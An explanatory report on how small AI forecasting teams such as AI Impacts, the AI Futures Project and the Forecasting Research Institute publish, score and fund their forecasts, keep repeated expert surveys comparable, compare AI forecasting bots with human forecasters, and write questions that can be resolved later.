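# How small AI forecasting teams build track records and keep repeated surveys comparable

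## What AI forecasting teams produce and how it can be judged

AI forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence. A question may be narrow (what score will the best system reach on a given test by December?) or broad (when will machines be able to do all human work?). Governments, companies and funders regularly act on guesses about such questions, mostly without writing them down. A few small organisations publish their forecasts and return to them later.

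These organisations publish their own forecasts and surveys of other people's forecasts. In a team's own forecast, named people state what they expect to happen, and readers can judge their accuracy once the outcomes are known. For a survey, the team collects forecasts from others, usually AI researchers, and reports the distribution of answers. A sound survey can report dates that turn out badly wrong, just as an accurate opinion poll can record a mistaken public. A survey is therefore judged first on how faithfully it measures opinion, and separately on how well its respondents forecast. Faithful measurement depends on whether the team reached the right people, whether those who answered resemble those who did not, and whether respondents understood the question as the team meant it.

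A 2021 blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, is an example of the first product. It described what he expected of AI over the next five years. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the post in April 2025, in *Introducing AI 2027*, and found it mostly right. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025; both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which in Alexander's view had not happened. Alexander was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's team, which is a reason to check his assessment. Anyone can do so, because the post is public and the events have dates.

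### The main groups

AI Impacts (2024) describes its work as answering "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". Its co-founder, Katja Grace, leads the research, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*. She led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time surveying researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues.

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 his team published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, by early 2028.

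The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, studies how people can make better forecasts. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that surveys more than 300 experts, 60 proven forecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public every month.

Four other groups come up often in this field. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI, such as the computing power behind each system and its scores on standard tests. Forecasters use its figures as a starting point and often agree to settle questions by them. AI Digest explains and demonstrates AI to a general audience. It also runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Metaculus is a website where volunteers post probabilities on public questions. The site combines them into a running community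 estimate, and its staff judge how each question turned out. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong results in forecasting competitions. Its members occasionally publish joint estimates, including some on AI.

The AI forecasting community is small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also co-founded AI Digest and belongs to Samotsvety, so agreement among those three teams is weaker evidence than agreement among teams that share no people.

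### Judging a team's own forecasts

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to resolve it, which means deciding what happened using criteria that the forecasters knew in advance. For example, LEAP's median expert expects $260 billion of private AI investment worldwide by 2030, and the question specifies the figure that the statistics website Our World in Data will report. This leaves little room for dispute in 2030, unlike a vague forecast such as "investment in AI will soar."

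A track record is the full set of forecasts that a person or group published before the outcomes were known, together with their scores. If a forecaster made forty predictions, the six correct ones that people remember are not a track record. Kokotajlo's 2021 post calls for some of the same caution, since readers heard of it because it held up, and people rarely share the 2021 posts that did not. His team's later work is a fairer test because people were watching from the day it appeared. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025.

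Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 70% to each of twenty events and about fourteen of them happen, those forecasts were well calibrated. A single event cannot show whether she is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% events fail to happen about 30% of the time.

Scenarios are harder to judge on this basis, because a scenario is a single path and its authors may not think that path likely. By the time AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff it describes had moved from 2027 to 2028. He kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely single year. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance that events move that fast or faster.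 If 2027 passes without a takeoff, that alone won't show that the team was wrong, because it did not claim that the takeoff would happen by then. But if a team can excuse any miss by saying "it was only a scenario", readers have nothing to score, so the probabilities published alongside a scenario matter as much as the story.

Superforecasters already have a track record, because they were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP includes sixty of them, and their forecasts sometimes differ sharply from those of the subject experts. The median expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 8%. The superforecasters' record counts in their favor, but they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions, and it is not obvious how much of their skill carries over to AI.

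### The forecasts that matter most

The questions that draw most attention to this field are about machines matching or surpassing people at everything. ESPAI defines this in two ways, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives the wording. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, working without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts once a machine could do it, even if every employer still hires people.

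Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are decades apart, although their definitions sound similar. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that only the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The gap remained in AI Impacts' latest round, which was collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

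Anyone who quotes such a date has to quote the right definition with it, and even specialists can get it wrong. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), discusses the ESPAI results but defines HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it is much easier to meet because it covers most professions rather than every task and compares machines with a typical human rather than the best one.

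Forecasts of this kind are close to impossible to score. A forecast of 2098 will resolve after nearly everyone who gave it has died, and one of 2042 will resolve too late to help anyone decide whom to trust now. Some questions never resolve. For example, ESPAI respondents also estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, and nobody could score their estimates if it did. The focus on feasibility also makes scoring harder. For individual tasks, the 2023 survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to. If no laboratory chooses to, a judge has to decide whether one could have.

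Teams therefore ask to be judged on questions that resolve soon. In January 2026 Lifland invited readers of the AI Futures Project's blog to forecast that year's test scores, company revenues and public opinion, which people can look up once the year ends. Such questions can help test longer-range forecasts, because a forecast for 2030 usually implies something about the next year. If a team keeps getting the next year wrong, readers should trust its later predictions less. However, a team may succeed in the short run by extending a trend line, which doesn't help it predict when the trend will break or what will follow from it.

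ESPAI offers some evidence that expectations about the near and distant future are only loosely related. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. Respondents' views of the distant future therefore changed mainly for reasons other than a new view of these tasks. Accurate forecasts for the tasks would be only weak evidence that the 2047 date for HLMI is accurate.

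The Forecasting Research Institute has tried making a vague question scorable with a panel vote, which can resolve the question even though no statistic could. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked its experts what share of the LEAP panel would, in December 2030, pick each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to pick the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. The readers were right, because an expected share of votes is not the probability of an outcome. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that she will win.

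### Why a survey date moves

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as they know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace gives two reasons to ask researchers about the big dates even if the answers cannot be scored. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and a survey can show that to be false whether or not the worry is justified. Second, policy rests on guesses about the future in any case, and she would rather have many informed people's guesses in the open than the unspoken guesses of whoever happens to decide.

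Both reasons depend on the survey recording opinion accurately. The 2023 round had a response rate of 15%, so it could suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. To limit this, AI Impacts kept the topic vague in its invitations and paid respondents $50. Its most persuasive check found that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That would be hard to explain if worried researchers had been much more likely to respond. The check doesn't address who was invited. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

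A single survey round measures opinion at one time, so finding a trend takes repeated rounds. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, while a panel, such as LEAP, goes back to the same people. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a repeated cross-section, in which AI Impacts reran its 2016 questions almost unchanged. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues that used both methods. Newly contacted researchers held views much like those of the 2016 respondents. In a small group who had also answered in 2016, the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. A panel avoids the problem of different people answering each round, but it is hard to keep large.

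The 13-year fall in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, shows why such details matter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, which gave researchers good reason to change their minds. But AI Impacts also widened the survey, from authors at two conferences in 2022, NeurIPS and ICML, to authors at six venues in 2023. If the newcomers expected HLMI sooner, the date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences and, where they checked, found opinions very similar to those of the whole sample. This makes a real change of opinion the better explanation.

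The form of the question could have moved the date just as far. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and asks the other half how likely it is to arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, a difference larger than the shift since 2022. If AI Impacts had switched from one form to the other between rounds, the forecast could have appeared to change dramatically even if respondents' views had not. It used both forms and weighted them equally, and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

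Part of the record changed without any change in the survey responses. AI Impacts first reported the date from its 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after revising its code and cleaning the data more carefully. Portfolio's article on the latest round still gives 2059.

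## Choosing how the team is organised

The people who start a decade-long survey, or pose a question that resolves in 2030, may leave before it is finished. How a team divides and funds its work affects whether anyone is left to repeat the question or score the answer. The main groups in this field use five different arrangements.

AI Impacts is a small research group that surveys people outside the group. In November 2026 it listed one researcher, Katja Grace, and two people in support roles. It brings in collaborators when it needs them, such as the researchers at Yale and Oxford who worked with it on its first survey.

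The AI Futures Project employs its forecasters. In November 2026 it had seven staff with distinct jobs. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast AI capabilities and lead work on the team's model of AI progress, Romeo Dean forecasts chip production, and two of the seven mainly handle operations, communications and hiring.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of forecasters. The institute's researchers write the questions and analyse the answers. Most of the institute's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* adds $10,080,000 over three years for the institute's wider work.

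Samotsvety is a closed team, so outsiders can read its estimates but cannot add to them. Metaculus is an open platform, but it also has a closed team of Pro Forecasters, drawn from the best performers on the site. They wrote Metaculus' *Research Agencies Outlook* (2025), a report on American science budgets for the Abundance & Growth Fund.

| Group | People | Known money | Publishing rhythm | Who resolves the questions |
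|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One researcher and two support staff (November 2026); surveyed researchers make the forecasts | Over $705,000 received by July 2022 | Four rounds, 2016 to 2024; the last came out in September 2026 | Nobody yet, for its main questions |
| AI Futures Project | Seven staff, who make the forecasts (November 2026) | $4.49 million raised (September 2025) | Twelve blog posts from late June 2025 to late January 2026 | The team itself, for AI 2027's predictions about 2025 (February 2026) |
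| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public on its panel (begun June 2025) | $10.08 million over three years (February 2025); $1.07 million over two years for the panel (undated) | Eighth wave in April and May 2026 | Staff, using named outside data; a panel vote for some vague questions (December 2030) |
| Metaculus | Volunteers, 1,130 of them in its Spring 2026 Cup | Share of a $121,124 tournament contract (undated) | Continuous | Metaculus staff |
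| Samotsvety | A small closed membership | Not applicable to a single project | Occasional joint estimates | Organisers of the competitions its members enter |

### Surveying with a very small staff

A few people can run a large survey because the respondents do much of the work. In 2023, 2,778 researchers each spent about 15 minutes on AI Impacts' survey. The main known expense is paying respondents, which AI Impacts puts at about $100,000 for some 2,000 people. That is a lot for such a small group, which had received a little over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy in total by July 2022, according to a summary of its funding.

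The payments may have helped the 2023 survey reach its 15% response rate. A survey of similar size by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited AI researchers in much the same way, had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts also sent an advance notice and many reminders, so it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the payments.

The model's weakness is that it depends on so few people. In October 2023 the AI Impacts wiki listed four full-time staff, and by November 2026 the group listed all four as past contributors. Grace's long leadership has helped to keep the questions stable, but it also puts the series at risk if she stops. Publishing the analysis code makes a handover easier, and AI Impacts did this in December 2024, when Ben Weinstein-Raun reanalysed the 2023 data.

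The other drawback is slow publication. The latest results took 21 months to appear, although Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". Her post that month was the only one on the AI Impacts blog between December 2024 and May 2026. The published answers predate AI 2027. The delay does little harm to the long-run trend, because the answers still show what researchers thought in December 2024. It matters much more to a policymaker who wants to know what researchers think now.

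A small staff also has fewer people to catch mistakes. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of its latest results, calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but it also gives 2,778 respondents for 2023, more than the 1,580 in its title. The mistake doesn't change the findings, but a second reader would probably have caught it.

### Forecasting under your own name

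The AI Futures Project can publish faster because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else's answers. Its blog carried three posts in January 2026, and the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a "Q3.5 Timelines Update" from November. A small team can also connect subjects that a questionnaire has to treat separately. Lifland and Halstead can use Dean's forecast of chip supply in their forecast of capabilities, and the team can then write a scenario that traces the consequences for companies and governments.

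Much of this work is hard for an outsider to check, though. In its 2025 appeal on the funding site Manifund, the AI Futures Project described its forecasts as informed guesses. Its inputs included trend extrapolations, detailed spreadsheets, industry rumours, conversations with experts and tabletop exercises. In these exercises, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing roles such as the US president or the head of a leading AI company. Readers can inspect a spreadsheet, but they have to rely on the team's judgement of how credible a rumour was.

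Frequent updates can also confuse readers. In January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how their forecasts had changed since AI 2027. A team that revises its forecast dates every few months needs to keep each old version easy to find, or readers will lose track of what it said and when.

A team that grades its own predictions, as the AI Futures Project did with AI 2027, is likely to interpret ambiguous outcomes in its own favour. Individual members can offset this by also forecasting on platforms where other people do the scoring. Lifland does so on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which is run by the American think tank RAND. He was first on its leaderboard in 2025 and second on its all-time leaderboard in November 2026. His ranking is some evidence of his general forecasting skill, but it doesn't show whether a particular scenario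 about AI is sound.

### Panels, platforms and closed teams

A standing panel can react to the news and still produce a series. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the institute ran its eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Eight waves in about a year is less frequent than "monthly" suggests, but far more frequent than AI Impacts can run its surveys.

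The panel also collects forecasters' reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a split over how soon governments will restrict AI models. Forecasters who expected early restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions replied that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action. A reader who sees only a median date would miss this disagreement and not know which events should change the forecast.

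More staff and money do not prevent reporting mistakes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's misworded "rapid progress" forecast showed. In the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one reader credits a pseudonymous critic, titotal, with an important part in getting it corrected. Readers could find the problem because the institute had published its exact question wording, which smaller teams can also do at no cost.

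Metaculus can keep many questions open at once because it doesn't pay most of the people who answer them, but volunteers choose which questions to work on. Of the 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Cup, only 54 were what Metaculus calls high-participation forecasters, meaning they answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A community estimate on an obscure question may therefore come from a few people who each spent a few minutes on it.

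A closed team avoids that problem by putting all its members on the same question. This suits work like the Pro Forecasters' report on science budgets, whose client wanted to know whether Congress would accept deep cuts to the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The Pros expected both agencies to avoid the deepest cuts. They also identified the remaining risk, which for the National Science Foundation was a $2 billion gap between the House and Senate proposals. A client can use an answer like that immediately. But a team of a dozen or so cannot show how opinion varies across a profession, and if its members learned to forecast together, they may share the same blind spots.

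### Who pays, and whether it affects the results

Two funders appear repeatedly in this field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, had given AI Impacts over $450,000 by July 2022, more than any other listed source. It is also a main funder of the AI Futures Project, to which it gave $1.44 million in 2025, alongside $3.05 million from private donors. Open Philanthropy has supported most of the others. Before its 2025 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, it had recommended $6,305,675 for the institute over three years, a figure last updated in June 2023. It also recommended $550,000 to Sage, which produces AI Digest, and contracted the forecasting company Hypermind for $121,124 to run a tournament on AI development with Metaculus.

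This leaves several groups exposed to a decision by one funder. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, although it says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as one for work on transformative AI. Teams that forecast AI are probably safer than teams that study forecasting in general, because that fund supports AI work. Even so, a panel is hard to fund with short grants. LEAP's dedicated grant covers only two of its three years, so the institute has to fund the third from its general support or elsewhere. If the money ran out after the second year, the institute would lose the part of the series that cost the most to build.

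The more common worry is that a survey funded by people concerned about AI may be biased towards finding that researchers share their concern. Open Philanthropy filed its grant for the expert panel under potential risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts describes itself as part of the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

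Grace accepts that funding is a fair question, but says money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to respondents, to reduce bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on making the sample more representative and then distort the answers to please a donor. She adds that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might also have reason to pay respondents, but says her team doesn't make decisions that way.

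Her argument works well against deliberate distortion, but less well against a subtler effect, in which funders choose people who already share their interests and those people choose the questions. This can shape what the public hears even if nobody distorts a result. The first reply also dates from October 2025, before the Forecasting Fund closed, and would be weaker if money became scarce.

The survey's design protects against bias better than the argument about motives does. AI Impacts found that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates, so its name does not seem to attract or repel many people. It also asked half the respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Some sympathetic researchers seem keen to take part, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety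 had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that at most about a tenth work on AI safety. Critics also disagree about the direction of any bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

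At the AI Futures Project, the team's own views are a greater concern than its donors. Its fundraising appeal started from the claim that many influential people barely pay attention to artificial general intelligence and that society isn't ready for it. Thomas Larsen, one of its two research leads, previously founded an advocacy group and is the lead author of AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that illustrates the team's recommendation to American policymakers. A forecast of slow progress would make such recommendations less urgent. But in the same appeal, the team said it was especially keen to write a new ending with longer timelines, to make clear that it was not confident of a 2027 date. It makes sense for readers to judge the forecasts separately from the policy advice, by checking them against outcomes.

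The groups also recruit from one another. Kokotajlo is on AI Impacts' list of past contributors, and Larsen once did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where AI Impacts is based. Agreement between AI Impacts' surveys and the AI Futures Project's forecasts would still be some evidence for their shared conclusions, because thousands of outside researchers answered the surveys.

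### Sharing the work

The AI Digest survey is an example of how little a forecasting project can cost when several groups contribute. Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* records a $7,275 contract, awarded in November 2024, for a set of questions about AI capabilities in 2025. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, says Lifland led the work. AI Digest then put the questions to the public and published a first analysis of the forecasts. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project joined it for a later analysis.

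The LEAP grant is nearly 150 times as large as that contract. The comparison understates the full cost of AI Digest's work, because the $7,275 paid for writing the questions, while Sage's other grants and the partners' own budgets supported the website and the staff who did the rest. It still shows that a new team can use an audience someone else has gathered and data someone else already collects, instead of building everything itself.

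The drawback of this arrangement is that one person can have several roles, as Lifland does here. This needn't spoil the results, since many of the questions concern published test scores and company revenues. For questions that call for judgement, the team should choose a resolver who neither wrote the question nor entered a forecast.

### How far AI systems can do the forecasting

A team might now hope to replace some of its forecasters with AI systems. Metaculus has compared the two by giving a team of the best bots and a team of its Pro Forecasters the same questions before anyone knew the answers. Each bot is a language model connected to software that searches for news, prompts the model for a forecast and submits it. In Metaculus's head-to-head score, zero is a tie and a negative number means the bots did worse.

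| Quarter | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter, 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter, 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter, 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros did better than the bots each time, though the result for late 2024 could be due to chance. The gap was larger in 2025 than in 2024, which is surprising given how quickly the models improved. The intervals overlap and the questions changed from quarter to quarter, so this is weak evidence that the bots were falling behind. The results do show that better models had not closed the gap by the middle of 2025.

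In May 2026 the Pros still led every individual bot on Metaculus' running leaderboard, and the best model was about 16 points behind. The bots do much better against ordinary participants. A bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd against 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Cup, inside the top 3%. Part of that success came from answering every question, which most people don't do. Among the 54 people who answered most of the questions, the bot again ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

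The Forecasting Research Institute has reached a similar result with ForecastBench, its ongoing test of language models. In October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. Over the previous year, the typical member of the public had dropped from second place, behind the superforecasters, to 22nd. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $100,000 to work on a benchmark of this kind.

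If recent trends continue, the models will match the best human forecasters fairly soon. The institute's trend line crosses the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus' trend line reaches the Pros' score around June 2027. The dates differ partly because the tests differ. ForecastBench generates half its questions automatically from data series and gives its baseline models no news, while Metaculus' staff write their questions and let the bots search. Both dates assume that the models improve steadily while human scores stay the same, but people can use AI too. In one experiment with 991 participants, a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

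Some researchers have claimed that AI models forecast as well as superforecasters, mostly after testing the models on questions whose answers were already known. Such tests are easy to get wrong because the model may have seen the outcome in its training data, or a search may return an article written after the event. A team that wants to rely on a bot should first run it alongside its human forecasters on open questions for some months and compare the scores.

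Bots are attractive because they are cheap. The top 15 in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament cost their makers about $1.40 per question. At that rate a team could forecast a thousand questions for $1,400 and update them whenever it liked. It would still need someone to watch the results. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and about two-thirds of the prize-winning bot makers in that tournament checked their bots' work by hand.

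Bots cannot replace a survey like ESPAI, however accurate they become, because a model's forecast isn't evidence of what AI researchers believe. They also have no better record than anyone else on questions that resolve decades from now.

### Which model suits which task

A team that wants to know what AI researchers think has to survey them, because a panel of skilled forecasters can't stand in for them. By AI Impacts' figures, paying respondents in a large survey round costs about $100,000. The round also needs an analyst with time set aside to publish the results. A team that can't afford both is better off running a smaller survey. A round every year or two is enough to follow slow changes over a decade.

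A standing panel suits a team that wants to track monthly changes in opinion and learn who was right. LEAP's dedicated grant is about $535,000 a year, on top of the institute's general funding. Most of a panel's value comes from the later waves, so a funder should choose one only if it can commit for at least three years.

Named forecasters are the better choice for working out how chips, research and politics might interact over the next two to ten years. In 2025 the AI Futures Project asked for $1.9 million to fund five people until the end of 2026, and up to $4.7 million to make five more job offers. Such a team should publish probabilities with its scenarios and choose an outside grader before the outcomes are known.

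An open platform is cheaper for a large number of clear questions that resolve within about a year, and bots can supply a first forecast where few volunteers take part. A closed team of proven forecasters suits a single decision due within weeks. A group with less than $10,000 can do something useful if it writes twenty or thirty good questions, posts them on a site that already has an audience, and finds someone who hasn't forecast on them to resolve them at the end of the year.

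## Writing and publishing forecasts that can be checked later

A forecast question is well written if two people who disagree about AI would resolve it the same way, so the text has to contain everything the resolver needs. A team can publish a forecast that meets this standard by choosing the quantity, specifying the source and date that will decide the answer, stating the current value, saying what happens if the source disappears, giving a probability or a range, recording the date of the forecast, and keeping old versions public.

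Someone might have predicted in February 2026 that "AI agents will be widely used by 2027", where an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong because "widely" sets no threshold and "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

### Choosing the quantity

"Widely used" could refer to how many people use agents, how many companies do, or how much customers pay for them. Suppose the team chooses revenue and uses Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, as its example. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Claude Code's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) at over $2.5 billion in early February 2026. The team can then turn the claim into a question: "What will Claude Code's annualised revenue be at the end of 2026?"

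The question is much narrower than the claim. It leaves out agents that do other kinds of work, and revenue could grow because a few large customers pay more. A team that cares about the wider claim should add companion questions, such as one on the share of companies using agents in a named business survey. Lifland described the underlying trade-off in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific course of events is useful even if that course is unlikely.

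Outsiders sometimes have to define the terms of a company's forecast so that it can be checked. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without saying precisely what would count. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research defined the prediction so that it could be proved false, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The group also wished Anthropic had made predictions for the period before 2027. An outside definition is better than none, but Anthropic could still say it meant something else.

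Some quantities cannot be observed. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader of the project's update objected that no company actually faces this choice, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland could not settle a dispute about whether the milestone had been reached. A team member agreed that this was a weakness but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested defining the milestone as the point when a company's spending on AI reaches a set fraction of its payroll. That would be easier to check if companies published both figures, but a company could spend heavily on AI and still need every engineer.

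### Fixing the source and the date

Anthropic's announcements are the natural source for resolving the Claude Code question. Companies often report round numbers, so the team should decide in advance how to read "over $2.5 billion". The simplest rule is to treat it as exactly $2.5 billion.

Test scores need the same care, because one model can have several scores on the same benchmark (a standard test). SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute uses only 484 of them, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on each problem. A question about "the best score on SWE-bench Verified" leaves the resolver to choose between Epoch AI's result and the developer's.

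The AI Digest survey for 2025 had a similar problem with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems. The score used to settle the question came from Gemini 3 Pro and covered five of the seven. Epoch AI noted that two other models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Question writers can prevent arguments by stating whether a partial test counts and by ruling out untested models.

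Scores can also change after the closing date. The survey's result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis. With a fixed deadline for corrections, such as 31 January, everyone would know which number to use.

Even a closing date can be ambiguous. The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", and a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) asked which time zone that meant. The first and last places to finish a day are 26 hours apart. The difference hardly matters for a survey deadline, but it could decide a question about a model released on New Year's Eve. Stating the closing time in UTC, such as "23:59 UTC", avoids the problem.

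For opinion polls, the author should also name the months to be averaged, because the choice can change the result. The share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem averaged 0.38% from September to December 2024, but 0.45% from March to December.

### Stating the current value

Many forecasters start from the current value and apply a growth rate, so an outdated figure can distort their answers. In its 2025 survey, AI Digest asked people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. It gave the current total as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure in that total dated from August 2024, four months before the survey. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined total of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

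A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have answered about $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second. The actual total was $30.4 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the error. This clause would have protected the question: *"OpenAI's figure is for August 2024. Forecasters should adjust for growth since then, and the organisers will announce any newer figure and let people revise their answers."*

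Correcting a survey after launch can leave respondents forecasting from different figures. The survey first gave the best SWE-bench Verified score as 55%. OpenAI then announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7%, and the organisers updated the figure several weeks after launch. Some respondents had already reasoned from 55%. When the AI Futures Project reported how its staff had done, it sensibly ranked people who forecast before the o3 announcement separately from those who forecast after it. It could do this only because the organisers knew when each person had answered.

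The author should also state any limit on the answer. On RE-Bench, the theoretical maximum score was about 1.82, the average of the limits for the seven problems, but some people forecast higher scores. The limits were under "more info", where respondents could easily miss them.

### Planning for a source that disappears or changes

Under its 2023 risk framework, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas, including their ability to persuade people. AI Digest asked whether the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which left the question without an answer.

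A suitable clause would have been "If OpenAI removes or redefines this category, a named judge will apply the original definition to the most capable model that OpenAI has released by the closing date." Using OpenAI's last rating would be simpler, but it would have made the answer "no" eight months early, whatever the models could do by December. A judge's ruling is partly a matter of opinion, and recruiting a judge takes time. For less important questions, the author can state in advance that the question will be void if the category is removed or redefined.

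A source can also remain available after people have stopped trusting it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. They found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the full set). OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks, so a rising score may partly reflect memorization.

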